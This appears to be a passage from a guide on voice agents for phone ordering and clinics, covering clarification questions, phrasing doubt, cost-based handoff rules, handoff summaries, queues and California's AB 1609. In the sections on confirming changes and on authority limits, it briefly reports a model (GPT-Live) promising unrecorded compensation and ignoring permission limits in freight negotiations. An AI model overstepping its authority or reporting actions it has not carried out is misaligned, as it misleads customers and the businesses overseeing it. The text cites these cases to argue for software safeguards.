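Modern agents often don't ask for clarification at all. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took written conversations and had language models write the next message in place of a teacher, emotional supporter or persuader. The models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the people's to include a request for clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment of what the other person had said.

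Requests for clarification were especially rare. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. In the emotional-support conversations, the human supporters did so in 3.1% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve the problem. It then asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters. Its requests for clarification rose only to 1.2%, and it did not make them where people had. Shaikh and colleagues also concluded that preference training, which teaches a model to write the replies that people rate highest, had widened the gap. This may be because raters who see a single reply tend to prefer an answer over a question.

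These models are now several generations old, and newer assistants ask more questions. But *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) still describes language models as rarely starting a repair themselves and often asking for clarification in ways that do not match people's habits.

A model that doesn't ask has to guess, and it may then stick to its guess. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in more than 200,000 simulated text conversations with 15 models (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025). They split the instructions for tasks such as writing a short program into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The models averaged about 90% when they got all the instructions at once and 65% when they got them in pieces.

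The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, answer too early, and then rely on their own wrong answers when more information arrived. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations. The simulated users were cooperative and always supplied everything the model needed, so real conversations could go worse. The leading models of 2026 may recover better than those tested, but callers typically give an order piece by piece.

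*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research that found language models struggle to correct themselves without outside help but can often fix a mistake when given its location. A voice agent could therefore ask a question that locates the error, such as "Did I get the number of pizzas wrong?" If the caller says "yes," the agent can reconsider that part of the order.

The same paper cites a finding that a model can sometimes respond just as well when all of its own earlier replies are removed. After a correction, a developer could have the model reread the caller's words without those replies, so that its first interpretation has less influence. This won't always work, because a caller's "yes" can't be understood without the question it answers.

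### Why a good question can hide the next mistake

Asking clarifying questions has a side effect that designers could easily miss. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a text assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two clarifying questions. Each person then received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that broke one of them.

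People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the recommendations, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations without changes, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76% compared with 61%), so the questions made people less critical in general.

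The effect was strongest where the assistant had asked a question. People accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the user would install a smart lock themselves or have someone else do it. It followed the answer but chose a lock that would arrive after the user's deadline. People may have assumed from the question that the assistant had dealt with the whole installation.

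Participants in this experiment did not speak aloud, and they worked from an invented scenario, whereas customers know their own lunch order better. Even so, an agent that has just asked "Chili instead of fries?" should not assume that the customer will notice if it enters the wrong size of chili. It should still read back the answer and the details around it, such as the size.

### Saying only what the agent knows

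An agent admitting confusion should say what it understood and what it missed: "I have the combo and the lemonade, but I didn't catch what you want instead of fries." The customer then knows what to repeat. "I'm having trouble understanding you" is also honest, but it doesn't tell the customer how to help.

The agent should also avoid guessing at a cause. If it blames a bad line when the real problem is an unfamiliar accent, the caller will try to fix the wrong thing. The GP receptionist Emma asked a stroke patient not to use speakerphone, but the patient could not manage that, and it might not have helped.

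An agent can understand a correction and still fail to carry it out, so it should not say "I've fixed that" until the ordering system has returned the changed order. Before then it can say "I'm changing that to one pizza", and afterwards "Your order now has one pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese." If the change fails, it can say "I understand that you want one pizza, but the system won't let me enter it." If the ordering software was the problem with the professor's pizza order, that explanation would have spared him from repeating his corrections.

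A prompt instruction may not be enough to enforce this, given how often GPT-Live promised unrecorded compensation in the freight negotiations. In a cascade, software can hold back any sentence that reports success until the tool call has succeeded, because the reply exists as text before the caller hears it. Developers have less control over a speech-to-speech model that talks while the tool is still running. They can have it say only that it is checking, then give it the confirmed order to read out.

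### How doubt affects trust

When an agent answers questions as well as taking orders, the caller has to decide whether to believe it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how expressions of doubt affect this decision. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of written answers from an AI system.

People had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's mistakes, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend testing the exact wording with users.

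Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

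All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But people seem to treat "most likely" almost like "I'm sure", and "I'm not sure" almost like no answer at all. A developer who puts a confidence score of 60% into words can't count on callers to understand it as 60%. If the caller knows the right answer, as with an order, it is better for the agent to ask them. Otherwise, the agent can offer a way to check, such as a call back from a pharmacist.

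These experiments used text, and speech may change the results. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) found that adding a synthetic voice to a language model's answers on topics including health, medications and travel made people trust their accuracy more. A spoken mistake may therefore be more convincing than the same mistake on a screen. It is less clear whether "I'm not sure" works as well aloud as in writing.

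An agent's tone can also contradict its words. Listeners tend to hear fast speech and a falling pitch as confident, and a rising pitch, pauses and "um" as unsure. If an agent reads out a guess as smoothly as a confirmed order, it sounds more certain than it is. A guess about what the caller meant should sound like a question. If a developer adds "um" at random to make the voice sound human, callers will hear doubt where there is none and may learn to ignore signs of doubt.

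### Keeping doubt specific and rare

One objection to admitting confusion is that doing it often will wear callers out. The walkers on the simulated campus felt less successful when their guides admitted confusion more often, and patients complained about having to spell words for an AI receptionist. Callers will probably start ignoring warnings if they hear one in every sentence.

A calculation supports the objection. Suppose an order has five details and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it confirms them one by one, 19 out of 20 questions will be about a detail it already had right. At four seconds per question plus a pause of two or three seconds, the five questions take about half a minute.

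But never checking is also a poor choice, because there is about a 23% chance that at least one of the five details is wrong. A single read-back covers all five in one exchange. If the agent's scores or outside records give it reason to doubt one detail, it can ask about that one first and leave the rest for the read-back. Whether a question is worth the time also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

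When an agent is unsure about part of an order, it should ask a specific question, such as "Was that one pizza or two?", so the caller knows exactly what to check. A general warning at the start of the call, such as "I'm an AI and may make mistakes", is no substitute. It takes longer and doesn't help the caller find the error, because it applies equally to right and wrong orders.

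## When handing off is better than carrying on

An agent with low confidence in its interpretation of an order can place it anyway, ask the customer a question, or hand the order off to an employee. A wrong order wastes food, a question takes time, and handing off takes an employee away from other work. The agent should choose the option likely to do the least harm.

### The basic rule

The choice between carrying on and handing off depends on four quantities:

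- *p* is the probability that the agent gets the order right if it carries on.
- *E* is the cost of an error.
- *H* is the cost of a handoff, including the employee's time and the customer's wait.
- *e* is the probability that the employee gets the order wrong.

If the agent carries on, it makes an error with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. A handoff always costs *H*, and the employee's own mistakes add *eE* on average. The agent should therefore hand off when

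(1 − *p*)*E* > *H* + *eE*

Dividing by *E* and rearranging gives a threshold for *p*:

*p* < 1 − *e* − *H*/*E*

Suppose a wrong order costs $6, a handoff costs 90 cents, and employees get 3% of these orders wrong. (The costs in this section are illustrative.) The threshold is 1 − 0.03 − 0.15 = 0.82, so the agent should hand off any order it has less than an 82% chance of getting right.

The threshold depends heavily on whose costs the restaurant counts. The $6 might include the food, the customer's wasted time and the risk that the customer doesn't come back. If the restaurant counts only $2 for ingredients, the threshold falls to 52%, and the agent will keep orders it is almost as likely to get wrong as right. Companies can easily make this mistake, because they pay for every handoff while their customers bear much of the cost of errors.

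### When to ask first

Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of being right. It can ask "Was that one pizza or two?", which takes time worth 20 cents and raises the chance to 95%.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.20 × $6 | $1.20 |
| Hand off | $0.90 + 0.03 × $6 | $1.08 |
| Ask, then place the order | $0.20 + 0.05 × $6 | $0.50 |

Without the question, a handoff would be slightly better than carrying on. With it, asking costs less than half as much as either.

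This only works if the answer is informative. If the agent says "Sorry?" and its chance of being right rises only to 82%, asking and then placing the order costs $1.28, which is worse than not asking. The question has to raise the chance to more than about 85% to beat an immediate handoff. Asking callers to repeat themselves usually failed in the room-booking study, so it may not raise the chance enough.

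The agent can also wait for the customer's answer before deciding whether to hand off. Suppose the 95% is an average. In nine cases out of ten, the answer is clear and the agent's chance of being right rises to 99%. In the tenth, the answer is unclear and the chance falls to 59%. If the agent hands off only the orders with unclear answers, the average cost drops from 50 cents to 36 cents. An agent should therefore usually ask one good question, then hand off if it is still unsure.

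### When mistakes are expensive

Errors cost much more at a clinic. Suppose that booking the wrong kind of appointment or recording the wrong medicine costs $500 on average, a handoff to a receptionist costs $5, and receptionists make these mistakes on 1% of calls. The agent should then hand off if its chance of being right is below 1 − 5/500 − 0.01 = 0.98. An agent with a 95% chance of being right could carry on with a pizza order, but at the clinic it should hand off, because carrying on has an expected cost of $25 and handing off has an expected cost of $10 ($5 for the handoff and $5 for receptionists' errors).

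The agent should hand off more readily at the clinic than at the restaurant, even though a handoff costs more than five times as much at the clinic. This is because a handoff costs only 1% as much as an error at the clinic, compared with 15% at the restaurant. The clinic could use a much lower confidence threshold for questions about its opening hours.

A threshold of 98% is hard to use. The clinic would have to check about 750 past calls with similar scores to measure the agent's accuracy on them to within a percentage point. For rare and serious requests, it will never have that many calls. A fixed rule, such as having a receptionist check every change to a prescription, is more dependable than a score the clinic can't verify.

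### When the confidence score is wrong

The rule depends on the agent's true chance of being right, but the agent has only an estimate. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that it has a restaurant order right, when the true chance is 70%. The estimate is above the 82% threshold, so the agent keeps handling the order, at an expected cost of 60 cents by its own estimate. The true expected cost is $1.80, and a handoff would have cost $1.08.

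According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), these probabilities can't be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different kinds of cases. For example, a restaurant could set a higher threshold for customized orders if its agent tends to be overconfident about them.

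The score doesn't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If an agent scores an order at 88% when the true chance is 96%, it still correctly keeps the order because both are above the threshold. Developers should therefore focus on making scores reliable near the threshold.

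The threshold also depends on how busy the employees are. If the lunch rush doubles the cost of a handoff to $1.80, the restaurant's threshold falls to 1 − 0.03 − 0.30 = 0.67. The agent should now keep the order it has a true 70% chance of getting right, because a handoff would cost $1.98 and carrying on still costs $1.80. An agent without information about how busy the employees are will hand off too often at noon or too rarely at three o'clock.

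### Where the rule comes from

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out an early version for machines that recognize patterns such as printed characters. His 1970 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, considers a machine that can reject an unclear pattern and leave it for a person to inspect. Chow showed that the machine should reject a pattern when the probability of its best guess is below 1 − *t*, where

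*t* = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If a correct answer costs nothing, *t* is *H*/*E*, and Chow's rule is the same as the handoff rule with a person who never makes mistakes. In the restaurant example, Chow's rule would give a threshold of 85%, but the threshold is 82% because employees get some orders wrong too.

Later researchers took the person's mistakes into account. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called their approach "learning to defer". In their example, a model often misses a type of melanoma that lacks the usual dark pigment. Chow's rule would pass these uncertain cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting this type, the model should decide even when it is uncertain.

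For a voice agent, *e* should therefore be the employee's error rate on the order in question, not on the average order. A Spanish-speaking employee may easily take a Spanish order that the agent couldn't understand, but a worker who sees only the agent's faulty transcript may do little better than the agent, as probably happened with Presto's off-site workers. If *e* rises from 3% to 20%, the restaurant's threshold falls from 82% to 65%.

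Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if only accuracy matters, the model should defer whenever its chance of being right is no higher than the person's. This is the handoff rule with *H* set to zero. They also allow for an added penalty for asking the person. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as a weighted error plus a constant, which has the same form as *eE* + *H*.

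Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can be a mistake to train a model first and add the handoff rule afterwards. A simple model may not be able to learn every kind of case well. If it trains on all of them equally, it uses some of its limited capacity on cases that a person will handle anyway. Training the model and the handoff rule together lets the model use that capacity for the cases it will keep. The benefit is probably smaller for a large language model because its capacity is less limited.

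The same reasoning can help decide who should take the call. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes methods for choosing among several experts with different costs. Suppose the clinic's receptionist costs $5 per handoff and gets 5% of medication questions wrong, while its pharmacist costs $20 and gets 1% wrong. If each error costs $500, the expected cost per question is $30 for the receptionist and $25 for the pharmacist, so the agent should send these questions to the pharmacist.

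### A phone system that considered the queue

Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, applied a similar rule to real phone calls. They studied VoiceDialer, a system at Microsoft that connected callers to the employee whose name they said, choosing from more than 20,000 names. Under its fixed rule, a call could last at most four steps, and the system transferred the caller to a human operator if it made too many mistakes.

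The researchers had logs of about 60,000 calls from roughly one year:

| How the call ended | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The system recognized a name and connected the caller | 45% |
| The caller pressed a key to get an operator | 25% |
| The caller hung up | 13% |
| The system reached its mistake limit and transferred the caller | 12% |
| The system decided that the name was not in the directory and transferred the caller | 6% |

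Callers pressed a key for an operator about twice as often as the mistake limit triggered a transfer. Some probably never wanted to talk to a machine, but the difference suggests the limit often transferred callers too late.

Horvitz and Paek trained statistical models on the logs to predict, at each step, how the call would end and how long it would take. The models used inputs such as the confidence scores for the possible names, how often the caller had tried, and whether the same name kept appearing among the system's guesses. After the first step, the models predicted the outcome correctly 86% of the time, 17 percentage points better than always predicting the most common outcome. By the third step, accuracy had dropped to 69%, perhaps because the easy calls had already ended.

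The transfer rule compares the expected time to reach an operator by transferring immediately with the expected time to carry on with the system. The second time must include the wait for an operator if the system fails.

For example, suppose a caller has a 60% chance of success after another 20 seconds. Otherwise, the system will fail after 40 seconds and the caller will have to join the queue. If the wait for an operator is *w* seconds, carrying on takes an average of

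0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (40 + *w*) = 28 + 0.4*w* seconds

When the system's chance of success is fixed, the choice depends on the queue for a human. With a 30-second queue, carrying on takes 40 seconds on average, so the system should transfer the caller now. If the queue is 60 seconds, carrying on takes an average of 52 seconds, so the caller should stay with the system. The two options take the same time when the queue is about 47 seconds.

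The researchers tested their rule by replaying logged calls that they had not used for training, with operator waits from zero to two minutes. With no wait, the rule transferred every caller who had eventually asked for an operator before they asked. As the wait grew, it transferred fewer of these callers. With waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, the rule shortened the average call and made call lengths less variable.

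This is good evidence that a handoff rule should account for the queue, but the savings come from a simulation, and callers might have behaved differently if the system had transferred them earlier. The main simulations also assumed that operators always gave quick and accurate help, and they left out callers who hung up.

A bigger limitation for modern agents is that the rule minimizes time without penalizing errors. Calls were logged as successes when the system recognized a name and connected the caller, so some may have gone to the wrong person. Horvitz and Paek also describe a fuller model that includes staff costs, callers' frustration and the loss of callers who hang up. They did not test it, and a company would have to estimate all of these itself.

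### Fixed rules

Many phone systems use simpler rules. The trade publication No Jitter describes a common one, in which the system transfers the caller after a maximum number of tries. OpenAI's guide to prompting its real-time voice models gives developers a longer example. It tells the agent to hand off to a human in any of these situations:

- There is a safety risk, such as self-harm, threats or harassment.
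- The caller explicitly asks for a human.
- The caller is severely dissatisfied, as shown by repeated complaints or profanity.
- A tool has failed twice on the same task, or the agent has had three turns in a row with no input or no match.
- The request is out of scope or restricted, such as a request for medical or legal advice.

OpenAI wrote this example for gpt-realtime-1.5 and tells developers to choose their own limits. Its guidance for the newer gpt-realtime-2 is more flexible. It recommends confirming irreversible actions with the caller and offering a handoff after repeated tool failures or where otherwise appropriate.

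Fixed rules work without calibrated scores, employees can understand them, and a company can easily check whether the agent followed them. But their limits are somewhat arbitrary. Three turns without a match is the same limit that Bohus and Rudnicky described as typical in 2005, although speech recognition has changed a lot since then. Three failures may be reasonable when a caller is ordering a pizza, but even one may be too many when a caller is reporting a reaction to a drug.

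Counting failures also misses errors the agent doesn't notice, such as the half-and-half pizza order. In that case, OpenAI's example would trigger a handoff only if the caller complained repeatedly or asked for a person, so a restaurant should also count corrections to the same item.

### Which rules should override the score

A high confidence score should never cancel a handoff when there is a sign of danger. Suppose a clinic's agent picks up what may be the words "chest pain" but assigns a 99% probability to having misheard. If missing an emergency costs $100,000 and a handoff to the receptionist costs $5, the handoff is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is greater than 1 in 20,000, ignoring the receptionist's own mistakes. No current confidence score is reliable enough to rule out such a small chance.

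A handoff can still be dangerous if the caller ends up at the back of a queue. The agent should put the call first in line and tell the caller to contact emergency services if the danger is immediate.

Limits on the agent's authority should also override the score. An agent can be 99% sure that a caller wants a $400 refund and still not have permission to give it. Another example in OpenAI's guide has the agent hand off billing disputes over $50. Enforcing such limits in software is safer than relying on the model, which may ignore them, as GPT-Live did in one of the freight negotiations. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* now tells developers to have their application check permissions and confirmations before it carries out an action. If the software blocks the refund, it should also start a handoff so that the caller isn't left arguing with an agent that cannot help.

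Requests outside the agent's normal work need their own check. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the model's training data. If a customer says "half pepperoni and half cheese", the agent can resolve the ambiguity by asking a question. But asking a question won't give it the knowledge it lacks to negotiate a catering contract. Models often do badly on unfamiliar cases, so their confidence scores deserve less trust there. A separate filter can avoid relying on those scores by comparing the request with a list of permitted tasks before the agent tries to answer.

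A request for a person should also override the score. The score estimates whether the agent understood the caller, not whether the caller can use the agent comfortably, has failed on four earlier calls, or wants to discuss something private. The agent can mention the wait and offer to continue, but it should transfer the caller if they still want a person. Making callers ask several times, as GP surgeries can set their agents to do, wastes time and gives the agent almost no new information.

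Repeated failures and corrections should override the agent's confidence score because they suggest the score is wrong. If an agent gives 95% confidence to an order the customer has corrected three times, that score is almost certainly too high.

If the booking system is down, tool calls will fail for every caller, and a rule that hands off after two failures will send them all to employees who probably depend on the same system. The agent should recognize a general outage and offer to call back later instead of handing off.

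Anger is weaker evidence, because a caller may be angry about a policy that the agent has explained correctly. It makes sense for the agent to offer to transfer an angry caller to a person and let the caller decide.

### The case against too many handoffs

Each additional handoff usually prevents fewer errors than the last, which weakens the case for handing off whenever there is any doubt. Chow found the same in pattern recognition, where removing the last few errors generally requires rejecting too many inputs.

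Suppose a restaurant takes 1,000 orders and the agent's scores are perfectly calibrated. It gives 600 orders a score of 99%, 200 a score of 90%, 100 a score of 80% and 100 a score of 50%. With the same costs as before, the results are:

| Orders handed off | Handoffs | Needless handoffs | Wrong orders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 96 | $576 |
| Score of 50% | 100 | 50 | 49 | $384 |
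| Score of 80% or less | 200 | 130 | 32 | $372 |
| Score of 90% or less | 400 | 310 | 18 | $468 |
| All | 1,000 | 904 | 30 | $1,080 |

The first 100 handoffs prevent 47 wrong orders, and the next 100 prevent only 17. Handing off every order is worse than handing off 400, even ignoring cost, because employees make more mistakes than the agent on the easiest orders.

The cheapest policy hands off 200 orders, and 130 of those handoffs are needless. The agent can't tell in advance which of the doubtful orders it would have gotten right, so it has to make some needless handoffs to catch the errors. A manager who looked only at the number of needless handoffs might wrongly conclude that the agent gives up too easily and lower its threshold.

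Handoffs also slow down help for everyone else. Suppose one receptionist spends an average of three minutes on each call and could therefore handle 20 an hour. If calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait in hours as *n* / (20 × (20 − *n*)), where *n* is the number of handoffs per hour:

| Handoffs per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes |
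| 16 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 57 minutes |

The wait rises steeply as the receptionist approaches full capacity. Going from 16 to 18 handoffs an hour raises the total wait for each hour's callers from 192 minutes to 486. Each extra handoff adds 147 minutes on average, with about 120 of those added to other callers' waits. In practice, some people would hang up before waiting that long, but then they would get no help.

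A clinic that estimates *H* from the receptionist's time and the transferred caller's own wait will miss most of this cost. Horvitz and Paek's transfer rule has the same weakness, because it assumes a single transfer barely affects the queue. Their earlier paper, *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004), combined predictions of failed calls with a model of the queue. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites more recent attempts to control how much work reaches each person.

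The queue should affect some decisions much more than others. Doubling the cost of a handoff lowers the restaurant's threshold from 82% to 67%, but the clinic's only from 98% to 97%. During a rush, the restaurant's agent can reasonably keep more of its doubtful orders and read them back to the customer. If the clinic's receptionists can't keep up, the clinic should hire more or give the agent fewer kinds of calls, because letting the agent guess would save little compared with the cost of its mistakes.

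## How the conversation reaches a person, and what stands in the way

An agent that decides to hand off still has to get the caller to someone who can help. On a phone line this takes several steps, and the handoff can fail at any of them.

### What happens during a handoff

Suppose the pizzeria's agent has entered two pizzas and the customer has objected twice, so the agent decides to hand off. It should first tell the customer, "I still have this as two pizzas and I can't change it. I'm getting someone at the counter, which should take about a minute." The customer then knows why the call is going quiet and can decide whether to wait. Without an explanation, they may think the line has dropped.

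The agent then has to find an employee who is free and can solve the problem. The first person to pick up might not know how to enter an order for a half-and-half pizza. When someone suitable answers, the agent passes on a summary, and the employee checks the main facts with the customer.

The agent should leave only after the employee has started talking to the customer. If it disconnects as soon as it has dialled the counter and nobody picks up, the customer is left alone on the line. But the agent should stop responding and halt any unfinished tool calls before it leaves. Otherwise it may answer a question meant for the employee, or a tool call could place the old order while the employee is entering the new one.

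### When the summary repeats the mistake

A summary saves the customer from starting again. But an agent that misunderstood the order will probably repeat the mistake in the summary. It might write "Customer ordered a pepperoni pizza and a cheese pizza and is unhappy." An employee who reads this might apologise, offer a discount and make those two pizzas.

The receptionists at the Gordon House surgery could easily see that a patient was not really named "Pizza", but nothing about an order for two pizzas looks wrong. The summary should therefore keep the customer's words separate from the agent's interpretation:

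| Part of the summary | Example |
|---|---|
| What the customer said | "One pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese" |
| What the ordering system contains | One pepperoni pizza and one cheese pizza |
| What the agent has tried | Changed the order twice; the system still lists two pizzas |
| What is in doubt | The number of pizzas |

With this summary, the employee knows what to ask about and knows that entering the order again may not work. A short recording of the customer would also help, because a transcript lacks whatever the speech recogniser missed.

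The employee still has to check the facts. Suppose employees receive 100 doubtful orders, and 30 of the summaries are wrong. An employee needs 40 seconds to take an order from the beginning, and employees get 3% of those orders wrong. Reading back a summary takes 6 seconds. Customers catch nine out of ten wrong summaries, and the employee then takes those orders again.

| What the employee does | Time for 100 orders | Wrong orders |
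|---|---|---|
| Trusts the summary | None | 30 |
| Starts again every time | 67 minutes | 3 |
| Reads back the summary and starts again if it is wrong | 28 minutes | About 4 |

Reading back the summary is nearly as accurate as starting again and takes less than half the time, but it depends on customers paying attention. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted about half the faulty recommendations. If customers caught only half the wrong summaries, about 15 wrong orders would get through. The employee can reduce this risk by asking an open question about the doubtful part ("How many pizzas would you like?") before reading back the rest.

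### Five ways to bring in a person

A transfer is only one way to involve a person:

| Method | How it works | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer with context | An employee reads a summary, then takes the call | The summary is wrong and the employee trusts it |
| Transfer without context | An employee takes the call and starts from the beginning | The caller has to repeat everything and may give up |
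| Scheduled callback | An employee phones the caller later | The number is wrong, the caller misses the call, or nobody phones |
| Employee listening in | An employee follows the call and can take over at once | The employee is following too many calls or hesitates to step in |
| Undisclosed remote worker | A worker does part of the agent's job without the caller's knowledge | The worker sees only a faulty transcript, or the caller would have objected |

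A transfer without context can be the better choice for a short order. The customer can repeat the order in less than a minute, and the employee hears it without the agent's interpretation. Such a transfer is much worse for someone who has just spent ten minutes describing an insurance claim.

A callback saves the caller from waiting in a queue, but the employee can't reach them if even one digit of the phone number is wrong. Using the number the call came from is safer, if the caller agrees. The caller may also miss the callback. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* describes a complaint from a New Yorker whose pharmacy had called for information it needed to fill a prescription. When the customer called back, they had to shout at the pharmacy's automated system for over four minutes just to leave a voicemail. A company that offers callbacks should let people who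 return a missed call bypass the agent.

An employee who listens in can catch a mistake that neither the agent nor the caller has noticed, whereas other kinds of transfer don't begin until someone detects a problem. The drawback is the cost, since the company saves almost no labour if each employee follows only one call. If an employee follows five calls and each needs help 10% of the time, there is about an 8% chance at any moment that two or more need help. Listening in therefore makes more sense for changes to a prescription than for questions about opening hours.

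A hidden remote worker could catch the same mistakes by listening to the caller, but Presto's off-site workers entered orders from text. Hiding the worker does not improve accuracy.

### Queues, closing hours and outages

A transfer achieves little if nobody answers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Rick Chavez Zbur, a member of California's State Assembly, phoned a pharmacy to get medication for his mother. According to ABC 10's *California Bill Proposes a 5-Minute Limit on Customer Service Hold Times* (2026), he eventually drove there and showed the employees that he had been on hold for four hours. The problem was a shortage of people answering phones, so a voice agent that transferred him to the same queue would not have helped. An agent should check the queue before it offers a transfer, tell the caller the likely wait and offer a callback if the wait is long.

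Calls after closing time are easier to plan for. An agent that answers at 9 p.m. can tell callers at the start that no employee is available until morning. If it waits until it gets confused, the caller will have wasted several minutes before learning that nobody can take over.

An outage can prevent a handoff because the model that talks to callers often also decides when to transfer them. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok stopped responding, Claude for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Backspace sells telecoms services, so it has an interest in publicising such failures, and it names no company whose phone line failed. But a voice agent that depended on one of these models could have gone silent and been unable to start a handoff.

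The phone system therefore needs its own rule that works without the model. For example, it could play a recorded message if the agent has not responded within five seconds, and let callers press a key if their problem is urgent. Sending every caller to an employee would probably fail, because if a company receives 100 calls an hour and employees normally take 20 of them, an outage would increase their work fivefold. It would be better to connect urgent calls first and record the other callers' phone numbers.

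### How a company can gain from missed handoffs

A company pays for each handoff but loses no money that day when a caller gives up, which gives it a reason to avoid handoffs. Tracking the containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching a human, strengthens this incentive because the rate rises as much when a caller hangs up in frustration as when the agent solves the problem.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 calls a week. To reduce handoffs, it changes its agent so that it keeps trying for longer and callers have to ask several times for a person:

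| How the call ends | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent helps the caller | 500 | 540 |
| The agent makes a mistake that the caller doesn't notice | 50 | 80 |
| The caller gives up | 50 | 180 |
| An employee takes over and helps | 380 | 190 |
| An employee takes over but can't help | 20 | 10 |
| **Containment rate** | **60%** | **80%** |
| **Callers helped** | **880** | **730** |

The containment rate rises by 20 percentage points, but the company helps 150 fewer people. The agent solves 40 more problems by itself, so a manager could truthfully report that the agent is helping more callers than before.

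If a handoff costs $5, the company saves $1,000 a week, or less than $7 for each of the 150 additional people it fails to help. This could easily be a bad bargain. If 15 of them leave, the company has saved about $67 per lost customer. The savings appear in this month's staffing costs, but the customers who leave may never explain why.

Containment is still worth measuring, because employees have limited time and every call the agent handles well shortens the queue for others. But the containment rate does not measure how many people got help.

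### What callers say about automated service

In June 2026, Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service and so has an interest in the results, published a survey of 1,001 American adults. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports that more than half of the respondents had tried to get around a chatbot, and that 43.9% of those had yelled "human" or "person" on the phone. If the share who had tried was only slightly above half, roughly a quarter of all respondents had yelled. These figures don't support the article's subtitle, which attributes the yelling to "most Americans".

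Respondents also chose what frustrated them most:

| Most frustrating part of customer service | Share |
|---|---|
| A bot that doesn't understand them | 25.9% |
| Long hold times | 22.8% |
| Several transfers | 13.4% |

The gap between the first two could be due to chance in a survey of this size. But the answers suggest that callers may be just as annoyed if a confused agent transfers them to a long queue, or to an employee who transfers them again.

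More than half of respondents said they would give an automated system only three minutes before giving up. People don't always behave as they predict in surveys, so the true limit could be longer. Still, an agent that spends those three minutes on failed repairs will lose some callers before it offers to transfer them to a person, and those callers will count as successes in the containment rate.

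About 85% of people in the survey said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. That finding is convenient for a company that sells such systems, and the question assumes a success rate that callers can't verify in advance. Only 13.6% trusted AI to handle a complex request today.

### What California will require

California has passed a law that gives some callers a way to reach a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1609, which Zbur wrote, on September 28, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

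The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects people whose account address is in California. Neighbourhood pizzerias and most doctors' practices are therefore too small to be covered.

During its regular business hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

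- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request; or
- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect with them.

A customer who asks on Friday afternoon may therefore have to wait until Monday. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have let customers choose between an appointment and the earliest available employee, and would have required an estimate of the wait. The final text contains neither requirement.

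Once the customer has reached a person, the company must also try to keep any later hold to no more than 15 minutes and the total wait to no more than an hour.

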